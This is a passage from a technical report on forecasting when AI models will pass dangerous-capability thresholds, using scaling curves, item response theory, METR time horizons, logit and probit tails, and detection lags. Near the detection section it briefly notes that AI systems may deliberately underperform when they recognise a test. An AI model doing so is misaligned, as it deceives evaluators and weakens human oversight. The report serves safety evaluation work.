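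Compute also predicted performance inconsistently among closed frontier models. Using scores from public leaderboards, Zhang and colleagues found that performance rose clearly with compute on GPQA but showed no pattern on MATH Level 5 or a mock mathematics competition. The sample was much smaller than their main one, and outsiders can only estimate compute for many closed models. Still, the contrast suggests that forecasters should fit a separate curve for each kind of ability, because a curve for scientific knowledge may not describe mathematics or hacking.

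### One curve for each question

A benchmark score is an average over questions of very different difficulty. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, treats them separately. It gives every test-taker an ability, θ, and every question a difficulty, z:

P(correct) = σ(k·(θ − z))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, k, sets how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

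Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, applied this to language models and found that ability rose in a nearly straight line with log compute:

θ = a·x + b

Each question then has its own S-curve in compute, and the predicted benchmark score is the average of those curves. Suppose a benchmark has three questions whose curves have the same slope. The middle one follows the invented curve, with its midpoint at 10^26.5 FLOP, and the other two have midpoints at 10^25.5 and 10^27.5 FLOP.

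| Invented example | Easy question | Middle question | Hard question | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 82% | 18% | 1% | 34% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 99% | 82% | 18% | 66% |

The average score rises by 32 points, half as much as the score on the middle question. An S-curve fitted to a whole benchmark can therefore be much gentler than the curve for any one task in it. If a capability threshold depends on the hard question, the benchmark score of 34% overstates how close the smaller model is to passing the threshold, and the gentle slope understates how fast its chance of success will rise later.

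Truong and colleagues used 6,612 checkpoints (saved versions) of small models, which came in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 25 mixtures of data. The checkpoints had answered 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks, giving about 249 million responses. The method describes all of these responses with about 82,000 parameters, using one ability per checkpoint and two numbers per question.

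The researchers estimated the questions' difficulties from five of the data mixtures. For each of the other 20 mixtures, they estimated the models' abilities from only 50 questions per benchmark. They then extrapolated from smaller models to predict which mixtures would give the best billion-parameter model, and counted how often they ranked a pair of mixtures correctly.

The method matched the strongest conventional approach on three benchmarks and beat the alternatives on four. It found no useful trend on the remaining three, which the researchers think is because nearly all the questions were equally hard. Questions of equal difficulty give little information about models much stronger or weaker than that level.

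The test was about ranking data mixtures, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasting thresholds. In a second, more relevant experiment, the researchers split each benchmark into easy and hard halves, estimated ability from the easy half alone, and predicted how scores on the hard half would change with compute. The predictions were close on most benchmarks. Ability estimated from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, also predicted the trend on the harder ARC Challenge.

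A developer could use this method to infer a planned model's success on hard tasks from smaller models' results on easier ones. But it requires knowing the difficulty of the hard tasks in advance, and researchers estimate difficulty from the answers of earlier models. If every earlier model has failed a task, researchers can tell only that it is too hard for those models. Ho and colleagues had a similar problem when they fitted one S-curve per benchmark to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them.

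A single number for ability can also hide specialisation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the main factor in a large set of benchmark scores was largely a stand-in for model size. This makes the factor easy to predict from compute, but it may miss an ability that a developer has trained for directly. In Ho and colleagues' data, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A model trained heavily on hacking could likewise be more dangerous than its general ability would suggest.

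Truong and colleagues also applied the method to repeated attempts, an increase in the compute used after training. If a model has a chance p of solving a question in one attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

They estimated p from the model's ability and each question's difficulty, using 12 models, 120 questions and up to 2,500 attempts per question. With 50 attempts per question, their predictions were more accurate than the usual extrapolation for nearly every pairing of model and benchmark. One reason is that the usual method sets p to zero when a model fails a question 50 times, though the model may still succeed at least once in a thousand attempts. They call the evidence preliminary because the sample was small.

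### Accuracy and smoother measures

The choice of outcome measure can determine whether a trend with compute is visible. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how testers turn a language model's raw output into a score on a multiple-choice question. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Testers divide the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed answers, and mark the question correct if that answer has the largest share.

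The researchers measured, question by question, how strongly each stage of scoring correlated with training compute in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Once that probability was normalized against the other answers, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. The correlation was weaker still for accuracy, which scores each answer only as right or wrong.

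An invented question with two possible answers shows how this happens. The four models have steadily increasing compute.

| Model | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the wrong answer | Right answer's share | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 4% | 56% | Correct |
| B | 10% | 15% | 40% | Wrong |
| C | 20% | 25% | 44% | Wrong |
| D | 30% | 10% | 75% | Correct |

The probability of the right answer rises at every step, yet the mark goes from correct to wrong and back because the probability of the wrong answer also changes with scale, and less regularly. A smoother score does not always solve this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the truth, did not restore the link with scale, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

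Truong and colleagues took a similar approach. In their main version of the method, they fitted the curves to the probability of the correct answer, without dividing by the other answers. They also replaced the usual right-or-wrong likelihood with one based on the beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. In a simulation with the simpler form of the model, probabilities from two test-takers were enough to recover the questions' difficulties almost exactly, whereas right-or-wrong answers required at least 64 test-takers. The simulated probabilities contained very little noise, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

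A smooth measure doesn't directly predict whether a model will pass a threshold. An attacker needs a working exploit, so a high probability on the right line of code is useful only if the model produces the whole exploit. A forecaster who fits a smooth measure therefore has to convert the prediction back into successes, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the measure removed.

Long tasks also have no list of answers to compare. The closest equivalents are the share of repeated attempts that succeed and the number of steps completed. However, step counts, such as those from the simulated network attack, don't measure how often a model will finish.

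### Success against task length

METR's method uses pass-or-fail results on long tasks, but takes its measure of difficulty from people. For each task, the testers record how long skilled humans need. They then fit a logistic curve for each AI model that relates its success rate to task length, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe:

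P(success) = σ(β·(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human. METR estimates the curve's two parameters separately for each AI model. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took humans from one second to 30 hours. They took task lengths mainly from more than 800 timed human attempts, which totalled 2,529 hours, and used researchers' estimates for tasks without a human time. AI models attempted each task about eight times. Where tasks had continuous scores, the researchers converted them into passes and failures using human performance as the threshold.

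They chose the values of h and β that made the observed passes and failures most probable. They weighted each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, to keep large families of similar tasks from dominating the fit. By January 2026, METR (2026) had enlarged the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a human at least eight hours, up from 14.

The equation resembles the one in item response theory, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on how long humans take to do a task, whereas item response theory infers it from the AI models' own results. An AI model's horizon therefore does not depend on which other models were in the sample, and it is measured in time, which is easy to understand. METR also gives each AI model its own slope, whereas item response theory gives each question its own slope.

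Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h·((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

At p = 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% it equals one quarter. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes from 1 down to about 0.77. The table applies these two slopes to a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, the figure they reported for OpenAI's o3.

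| Success rate | Task length if β = 1 | Task length if β = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.5 hours | 31 hours |
| 50% | 110 minutes | 110 minutes |
| 80% | 28 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 90% | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 67 seconds | 17 seconds |

The right horizon depends on the threat. A company that wants to run an AI system unattended would care about the 99% row, while an attacker who can easily try many times might accept 10%. Both horizons lie far from the middle of the curve and depend heavily on its slope. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot confidently measure horizons at very high success rates, and METR (2026) reports that other reasonable curve shapes could as much as double some 80% horizons.

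A two-hour horizon means that an AI system has an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take a skilled human two hours, however long the system itself takes. METR (2026) cautions that the horizon is not the length of time the system can work alone. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar curve to nine existing benchmarks, with an extra term for the chance of guessing a multiple-choice answer, and found areas where AI could replace humans only for seconds or minutes.

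Training compute does not appear in METR's equation. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line between the logarithm of the horizon and release date, and a forecaster could do the same with log compute, writing ln h = c·x + d. Substituting this into the equation gives:

P(success) = σ(β·(c·x + d − ln t))

This is again a logistic curve in compute, with its midpoint at x = (ln t − d)/c. If β stays the same, each doubling of task length shifts the curve to the right by ln 2/c. The growth of the horizon per order of magnitude of compute, c, is hard to estimate when compute, data and algorithms all improve together.

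### Matching the method to the threshold

When a threshold is stated as a benchmark score, as in METR's template policy, the upper-edge curve is the natural choice because it shows the compute at which about one model in fifty would exceed the score. A forecaster would need a large, recent set of models and would have to refit the curve often in fields that progress as fast as mathematics. By choosing which models to test, Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full testing budget, and with as little as 5% on some benchmarks.

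A developer planning a larger version of its own models has better data than any outsider because it knows the compute, can keep the training recipe fixed, and can measure answer probabilities. Item response curves suit this case because the developer can test small models with little compute and predict results for each question. However, the evidence that ability is linear in log compute comes from models with at most a billion parameters, so the developer would need to check this on its own larger models.

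An outsider who does not know a model's compute has little choice but to start from its release date, as Pimpale and colleagues did. The resulting forecast can suggest when some frontier model will reach a given score. Their two-step method uses many ordinary models as well as the few at the frontier.

METR's curve is most useful when a threshold concerns a whole task that no benchmark score measures. If experts estimate that an attack would take a skilled person 40 hours, the curve gives a success rate for an AI model with a known horizon and slope. But human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, as Murray and colleagues' pilot showed.

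That pilot also suggests a way to combine the methods. Its experts tied their estimates of criminals' success to puzzles with known human solving times, and METR's curve predicts how often a model solves tasks that take humans a given time. A forecaster could fit the horizon to compute, use the fit to find the hardest puzzle that a planned model would solve reliably, and read the criminals' chance of success from the experts' estimates. Each step has its own error, and the experts disagreed so much that their estimates might well be the least reliable step.

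## From a fitted curve to the probability of passing

The curves in the previous section predict scores, success rates and time horizons. To turn such a prediction into the probability of passing a capability threshold, a forecaster has to compare it with the threshold and account for what the prediction leaves out.

### Deriving the probability

The derivation starts with a model's latent ability, A, which rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, C, apart from an error term, e:

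A = a + b·log C + e

The logarithm is base 10, so log C is the x of earlier sections, but a and b now describe ability and not the index. The model passes if its ability is above the threshold, T, which means that:

e > T − a − b·log C

Let s be the standard deviation of the error, and F the cumulative curve of e/s. The bell curve and the logistic distribution are both symmetric around zero, so the error is as likely to be above any value as it is to be below minus that value. This gives:

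P(pass) = F((a + b·log C − T)/s)

The fraction is the distance between expected ability and the threshold, measured in standard deviations. As before, normally distributed errors give a probit and logistic errors give a logit. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) derives the logit this way for wars, where researchers can't observe a country's propensity to fight, only whether it fought.

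The invented curve, P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−3(x − 26.5))), fits this form if, for example, ability is zero points at 10^24 FLOP and rises by 10 points per order of magnitude, the threshold is 25 points, and s is 6.05 points. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP then has an expected ability of 20 points. It passes only if its error is above five points, or 0.83 standard deviations, which has a probability of 18% under the logistic distribution.

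Pass-or-fail results cannot determine the size of a point, because the same models would pass if every ability, error and threshold were doubled. Software therefore fixes the scale by convention. *The Latent Variable Model in Binary Regressions* (Williams, 2024) explains that the logit sets the variance of the error at π²/3, or about 3.29, and the probit sets it at 1. The choice of scale changes the coefficients but not the probabilities. An order of magnitude of compute is a more useful unit than a point. The invented curve's standard deviation is 6.05 points, which at 10 points per order of magnitude is 0.605 orders of magnitude.

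A stricter threshold lowers every probability, while a smaller spread, s, pushes each one towards 0 or 1. Raising the invented threshold by five points moves the midpoint to 10^27 FLOP and cuts the probability at 10^26 from 18% to 5%. Halving s instead also cuts it to 5%, but raises the probability at 10^27 from 82% to 95%.

### What the spread contains

The spread combines at least four things. Models trained with the same compute differ in data and design. Test results vary by luck from one run to the next. Testers differ in elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance with good prompts and tools. Forecasters are also unsure where a loosely worded threshold lies. If these sources are independent, their variances add, as in this invented breakdown:

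| Source of spread | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude of compute) |
|---|---|
| Differences between models | 0.45 |
| Luck in testing | 0.20 |
| Elicitation effort | 0.25 |
| Doubt about the threshold | 0.25 |
| All four together | 0.61 |

The largest source dominates because the size of each source is squared before they are added. Running enough tests to remove luck would reduce the total only from 0.61 to 0.57, while removing the differences between models would reduce it to 0.41.

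Some of these sources shift the curve's midpoint as well as widening the curve. Poor elicitation makes models look weaker than they are and almost never stronger, so it pushes the fitted midpoint too high. Better algorithms lower the midpoint over time, and this movement appears as extra spread in a fit that pools several years of models. Partly for that reason, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recommends that training compute set a minimum, but never a maximum, for how strictly a developer controls access to a model.

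Uncertainty about the threshold also differs from the other sources because all models share it. Suppose ten models each have an 18% chance of passing. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 86%. If the models are identical and the only uncertainty is where the threshold lies, either all ten pass or none does, so the chance that at least one passes is 18%. Each model's probability is the same in both cases, so a forecaster estimating the chance for a whole industry has to specify how much of the uncertainty its models share.

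### Logit and probit in the tails

A fair comparison of the two curves gives them the same midpoint and the same standard deviation, 0.605 orders of magnitude.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Invented logit | Probit with equal spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 280 million |
| 10^24 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 10^25 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 10^26 | 18% | 20% |
| 10^27 | 82% | 80% |

The logit and probit curves are never more than about 2.3 percentage points apart, but at 10^24 FLOP their probabilities differ by a factor of about thirty. In the lower tail, each tenfold cut in compute divides the logit probability by about 20. For the probit, the divisor grows with each cut. It is about 370 between 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, and about 5,000 between 10^24 and 10^23 FLOP.

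Even the method of matching the probit to the logit affects the tail. The probit in the first section had a slope of 1.76, following a rule in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) that divides the logit's coefficients by 1.7 to minimize the maximum gap between the two curves. It gives a 1 in 185,000 chance of passing at 10^24 FLOP, while a probit with the same spread as the logit gives 1 in 56,000.

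Results near the midpoint will rarely show which curve is right, and *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (2015) reports that clear differences appear only with a large number of inputs. To rule out the logit's 1 in 1,800 probability of passing at 10^24 FLOP with 95% confidence, a forecaster would need about 5,400 independent models trained with that much compute, all of which had failed.

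Toxicologists face the same problem when they estimate the risk from tiny doses of a chemical. Their log-probit model has the same form as the formula above, with the dose in place of compute and each person's tolerance as the source of variation. *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* (Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam, 2009) compared this model with one based on a gamma distribution, another common bell-like shape. The two models agreed closely over most of the range that studies can observe, but at the dose where the log-probit model gave a risk of 1 in 100,000, the gamma model gave 1 in 100.

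One argument for the probit is that the spread is the sum of many small independent influences, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. Crump and colleagues show that this argument is weak in the tail. When they combined ten equal, independent sources of variation, a case that favours the argument, the bell curve was accurate for probabilities between 10% and 90%, but it gave 1 in 100 million where the true risk was 1 in 100,000. With other sources of variation, it overestimated the risk. A forecaster can therefore report 18–20% at 10^26 FLOP without worrying about which curve to use, but at 10^24 FLOP should give a range that covers both.

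### Averaging over an uncertain midpoint

The calculations so far have treated the midpoint as known. In practice, forecasters estimate it from a limited sample and usually plug the best estimate into the formula. This underestimates small probabilities.

If the midpoint of the equal-spread probit is equally likely to be 10^26, 10^26.5 or 10^27 FLOP, the probability of passing at 10^25 FLOP is 4.9%, 0.7% or 0.05% respectively, which averages 1.9%. The average is above the 0.7% at the middle value because a lower midpoint can add several percentage points, while a higher one can remove at most 0.7.

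If the uncertainty about the midpoint follows a bell curve with standard deviation m, the averaged probit is exactly a probit with spread √(s² + m²), because the two variances add. With s at 0.605 and m at 0.5, the spread is 0.785. The logit has no such exact formula, but a computer can draw many possible midpoints, calculate the probability for each and take the mean.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Probit, best-guess midpoint | Probit, averaged | Logit, best-guess midpoint | Logit, averaged |
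|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 600 |
| 10^25 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 10^26 | 20% | 26% | 18% | 25% |

Averaging multiplies the probit's probability by four at 10^25 FLOP and by forty at 10^24. It also narrows the gap between the two curves at 10^24 FLOP from a factor of thirty to a little over two. Much of the risk for a small model now comes from the possibility that the midpoint is lower than the forecaster thinks, and that possibility is the same for both curves. The value of m should cover only the error in estimating the midpoint. If s already includes doubt about the threshold, adding it to m would count it twice.

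King and Zeng give a quick approximation for the logit. If p is the plug-in probability and V is the variance of the index, the averaged probability is roughly:

p + (0.5 − p)·p·(1 − p)·V

At 10^25 FLOP, p is 1.1% and V is 3² × 0.5², or 2.25, so the formula gives 2.3%. This is below the true average of 2.9% because the approximation is less accurate when the uncertainty is large. The formula's first bracket sets the direction of the correction, which raises probabilities below one half and lowers those above it.

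Uncertainty about the slope matters most far from the midpoint. If the slope could be off by 0.5, the log-odds at 10^26 FLOP could be off by 0.25, but at 10^24 they could be off by 1.25.

The same error appears in quality control. *Precision follows the decision* (2026) examined release tests for 98 published product batches. For batches that were neither clear passes nor clear failures, averaging lowered the estimated chance of passing the next test by a median of 7 percentage points, and by as much as 18.

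Over many repeated samples, averaging gives estimates of a rare event's probability that are too high on average. King and Zeng accept this bias because the averaged estimates are typically closer to the truth in any one sample, and a forecaster has only one set of models. They prefer an unbiased version only for special cases, such as combining many small studies.

### When few or no models have passed

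Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a logit, finds the coefficients that make the observed results most probable. It fails when some level of compute separates all the models that pass from all those that fail. Suppose six invented models have 10^25, 10^25.5, 10^26, 10^27, 10^27.5 and 10^28 FLOP, and only the three largest pass. With a midpoint of 10^26.5, the probability of these results is 14% if the slope is 1, 59% if it is 3 and 99% if it is 10. This probability keeps rising towards 100% as the slope grows, so no finite slope is best. The fitted curve becomes a vertical step somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and every model outside that gap gets a probability of 0 or 1.

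Statisticians call this complete separation. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) cites a 1984 proof by Albert and Anderson that estimates are infinite only when the data are completely or nearly separated. Small samples are especially prone to complete separation. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), a paper on dose-finding trials, simulated treatments with no effect and found complete separation in 18% of samples of size 49, 3.4% of samples of size 98 and no samples of size 490. Separation is more common when an input has a strong effect. If the invented curve were true, six models at the levels above would give no finite estimate about 87% of the time.

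Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) warn in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* that removing inputs until the software gives a sensible answer typically removes the strongest predictors, which here would mean compute. Two better remedies keep compute in the model and add a little information to the data.

The first is a penalised fit, usually Firth's method. It works as if the sample also contained a few fractional observations, half passes and half failures, so no slope can fit everything perfectly. For the six invented models, it gives a slope of about 1.9 and a 5.6% probability of passing at 10^25 FLOP, compared with true values of 3 and 1.1%.

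The second remedy is a prior, which specifies the coefficients that are plausible before anyone looks at the data. Gelman and colleagues based their default on the observation that a typical change in an input rarely moves the log-odds by more than 5, which is enough to take a probability from 1% to 50%. With their prior, the curve fitted to the six models has a slope of about 1.65 and gives a probability of 8% at 10^25 FLOP. The prior lowers the slope this much because the invented curve is unusually steep by this standard, with log-odds that rise by about 7 over two standard deviations of compute in the sample. Gelman and colleagues describe the default as a placeholder to which users can add real knowledge. A forecaster might base a prior on the slopes of benchmarks that many models have passed and many have failed.

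Both remedies pull probabilities towards one half, which matters most for rare events. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with six events in 105 cases (5.7%), where Firth's method predicted an average of 6.4%. The paper's rough formula for the average prediction with one input is (k + 1)/(N + 2), where k is the number of events and N the number of observations. With one pass among 40 models, the formula gives 4.8%, almost double the observed 2.5%.

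Puhr and colleagues propose two corrections that make the average predicted probability match the observed pass rate. The simpler one keeps Firth's slope and re-estimates only the intercept. Neither helps when no model has passed, because matching an observed rate of zero would require a probability of zero for every model. If 40 models all failed, Firth's method without either correction would give them an average probability of passing of about 2.4%, entirely because of the penalty.

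Maximum likelihood has the opposite fault when a few models have passed and the estimates are finite. King and Zeng show that it makes rare events look too rare, even before a forecaster plugs in a best guess. By their rough approximation, two passes among 40 models would make the estimated log-odds about 0.24 too low, which understates the odds by about a fifth. They also show that models near the threshold are the most informative to test, because the information each model adds about the height of the curve is proportional to p(1 − p). On the invented curve, one model trained with 10^26 FLOP therefore adds about as much of this information as 270 models trained with 10^24.

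The most promising remedy is to use continuous scores instead of pass-or-fail results. In simulations where King and Zeng could observe the underlying continuous quantity, ordinary estimates were nearly unbiased even in small samples. They attribute most of the problem to converting that quantity into a yes or no. A forecaster who has scores can fit a line to them and then calculate the probability that a planned model will score above the threshold.

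This works even for events that have never happened. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, estimated the chance that one vote would decide a United States presidential election. There were no past cases to count, so they forecast each state's vote share, with its uncertainty, and calculated from this the chance of an exact tie in a state whose result would also decide the election. For a close contest such as that of 1992, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

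On the invented ability scale, five models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP might score about 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, all below the threshold of 25. A logit fitted to these five failures gives a zero probability of passing at every level of compute. But a line through the scores rises by 10 points per order of magnitude of compute and reaches 25 at 10^26.5 FLOP, the true midpoint. The scatter of the scores around the line gives the spread.

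The method assumes that the fitted line continues beyond the largest model. It also requires a threshold stated as a score, which may take expert judgment, and a score that keeps rising with ability. Benchmark percentages flatten near 0% and 100%, so a latent ability score like the one Ho and colleagues estimated would suit the method better.

### Passing and being detected as passing

Developers respond to test results, so a model that passes a threshold unnoticed triggers no new safeguards. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a theoretical model of this problem. It places danger on a single scale and orders tests by the level of danger that each can reveal. Testers take the highest level that any test reveals as their estimate, and the model assumes that tests never give false alarms. If the tests have a constant sensitivity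 k, and an AI system has a true level of danger y above the threshold T, then:

P(detected) = 1 − exp(−k·(y − T))

The detection likelihood is therefore close to zero just above the threshold and rises as the system gets further past it. If sensitivity varies, the area under the sensitivity curve between T and y replaces k·(y − T).

Bova and colleagues worked through illustrative scenarios in which danger is measured from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. The lag is the average number of steps between crossing the threshold and detecting the crossing. In two scenarios, the tests become much less sensitive above level 6, as they might if testers had not yet built harder tests.

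| Test sensitivity | Lag, if detected | Chance of missing the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| High at every level | 0.5 steps | Close to 0% |
| Low at every level | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| High up to level 6, then very low | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Low up to level 6, then very low | 1.27 steps | 40% |

The last row has a shorter lag than the second row, although its tests are worse, because the lag counts only the crossings that testers detect. Anyone judging a testing programme therefore needs both the lag and the chance of missing the crossing. When the researchers moved the threshold above the point where sensitivity dropped, the chance of missing the crossing was more than 80% even with the better tests.

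A forecaster can combine the detection formula with a probability curve. The next table does this with the equal-spread probit and the invented ability scale. It treats the whole spread as real differences in ability and assumes a sensitivity of 0.2 per point, so testers would detect a model five points above the threshold 63% of the time.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Probability of passing | Probability of passing and being detected |
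|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 10^26 | 20% | 9% |
| 10^27 | 80% | 53% |
| 10^28 | 99% | 90% |

A curve fitted to the thresholds that developers have announced resembles the last column. The relative gap is largest for small models, because those that pass usually pass narrowly. At 10^26 FLOP, testers would miss more than half of the invented models that pass.

The choice of summary score also affects the lag in detecting a crossing. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated tests of future AI systems every three months from 2025 to 2030, using the trend in METR's time horizons and assuming that a test costs twice as much when the task takes a human twice as long. The threshold was a horizon of about two weeks. When money ran short, the simulated testers dropped the hardest tasks first. A logistic fit like METR's still detected the crossing on time under large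 budget cuts. A weighted benchmark score, which gives more credit for harder tasks, worked well only with nearly the full budget, and otherwise detected the crossing late or never. The comparison favours the logistic fit because the simulation generated its results from the same kind of logistic curve.

Neither study measures how sensitive real tests are. Bova and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to infer a sensitivity from existing evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation. Real tests can also give false alarms, for example when a model has trained on the answers. Sensitivity may fall as systems become more capable, because competition leaves less time for testing and some systems may deliberately underperform when they recognise a test. The detection lag would then grow as models approached the thresholds that matter most.

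## Computing and reading marginal effects

A developer that has estimated a planned model's probability of passing a capability threshold will often want to know how much a larger training run would raise it. For a small increase, the answer is the marginal effect, which is the slope of the curve of probability against compute at the starting point. For a large increase, the forecaster has to calculate the probability at both levels of compute and take the difference, called a discrete change.

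### Deriving the marginal effect

For the logit, let u stand for the index, a + b·x, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Calculus gives the rate at which p changes with u:

dp/du = exp(−u)/(1 + exp(−u))²

This is the product of 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which is p, and exp(−u)/(1 + exp(−u)), which is 1 − p. The index rises by b for each unit of x, so the marginal effect is:

dp/dx = b·p·(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50%, where it is one quarter, so the marginal effect is at most b/4. The invented curve, P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−3(x − 26.5))), has a slope of 3, so its maximum effect is 0.75, or 75 percentage points per order of magnitude of compute. At 10^26 FLOP, where the probability is 18%, the effect is 3 × 0.18 × 0.82, or about 45 points. It is the same at 10^27 FLOP, where the probability is 82%, because p(1 − p) is equal at equal distances from the midpoint. At 10^25 FLOP, the effect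 is 3.3 points.

The probit formula has the same structure, with the height of the bell curve in place of p(1 − p):

dp/dx = b·φ(a + b·x), where φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π)

The bell curve is highest at z = 0, where φ is about 0.399, so the probit's maximum marginal effect is about 0.4 times its slope. The probit with the same midpoint and spread as the invented logit has a slope of 1.65, so its maximum marginal effect is 66 percentage points.

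The raw coefficients of a logit and a probit are not comparable, so the lecture notes *Binary Choice Models* recommend comparing marginal effects instead. The invented logit and its matching probit have slopes of 3 and 1.65, but their marginal effects are similar at 10^26 FLOP (45 and 47 percentage points) and at 10^25 FLOP (3.3 and 3.0). The effects diverge in the tail, as the probabilities did. At 10^24 FLOP, the logit's effect is 0.17 points and the probit's is 0.013, a thirteenfold difference.

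### Per order of magnitude, per doubling, per FLOP

The size of a marginal effect depends on the unit of compute. To convert an effect per order of magnitude to an effect per doubling, multiply it by 0.301. To convert it to an effect per FLOP, divide it by C·ln 10, where C is the compute in FLOP and ln 10 is about 2.303. The table applies these conversions to the invented curve, with all effects in percentage points.

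| Starting compute (FLOP) | Marginal effect per order of magnitude | Marginal effect per doubling | Actual gain from one doubling | Marginal effect per extra 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 10^25 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.14 |
| 10^26 | 45 | 13 | 17 | 0.19 |
| 10^27 | 45 | 13 | 10 | 0.02 |

The marginal effect gives a noticeably wrong estimate of the gain from even one doubling of compute. The estimate is too low when starting from 10^26 FLOP, because the curve steepens toward the midpoint, and too high when starting from 10^27, because the curve is already flattening. When a plan specifies the size of the increase, the discrete change is just as easy to calculate and avoids this error.

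The unit also changes where compute seems to have the largest effect. On the invented curve, the effect per order of magnitude is the same at 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, but the effect per FLOP is ten times smaller at 10^27, because an order of magnitude there contains ten times as many operations. An extra FLOP adds the most probability at about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, where the model has a 12% chance of passing. The effect per FLOP suits someone weighing the risk of a fixed amount of extra compute, while the effect per doubling or per order of magnitude suits a developer that plans each model's compute as a multiple of the last.

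### Five models and four answers

Suppose a sample contains five invented models, trained with 10^24, 10^25, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, which all follow the invented curve. A forecaster could summarise the effect of compute in at least four ways.

| Summary | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal effect at the mean | 10 points per order of magnitude | How fast would the probability rise for a hypothetical model with average log compute? |
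| Average marginal effect | 19 points per order of magnitude | If every model in the sample had slightly more compute, how fast would the expected share that pass rise? |
| Marginal effect at the frontier model | 45 points per order of magnitude | How fast would the probability rise for the largest existing model? |
| Discrete change from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | 64 points | How much would the probability rise if a developer trained a model with 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^26? |

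All four are correct and come from the same curve and models. The average x is 25.4, or about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is on the flat part of the curve, so the effect at the mean is small. The average marginal effect is higher because it includes the two models on the steep part. It is the average of 0.17, 3.3, 3.3, 45 and 45 points.

The effect at the mean also depends on which mean the forecaster uses. The raw FLOP figures average 2.2 × 10^26, which is near the midpoint, and the marginal effect at that average is 71 points. One very large model accounts for most of that average, so a forecaster should average the logarithms if the curve uses logarithms.

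The 45 points at the frontier model are a rate of change, which a developer could easily mistake for a forecast of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. On the curve, a tenfold increase adds only 17 points, because the model already has an 82% chance of passing. If its probability kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 100% after a 2.6-fold increase in compute.

### Averaging over real cases

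Political scientists, who use logits and probits to study votes and wars, have disagreed about which of the first two summaries in the table to use. In *Behind the Curve*, Hanmer and Kalkan (2013) argue against the effect at the mean because a case with average values for everything may be rare or may not exist. They reason that researchers collect a sample to learn about a population, so they should calculate the effect for every real case and then average. They found that 68% of the articles using models of this general kind in three leading journals in 2006 used the average case, and 1% used the observed cases.

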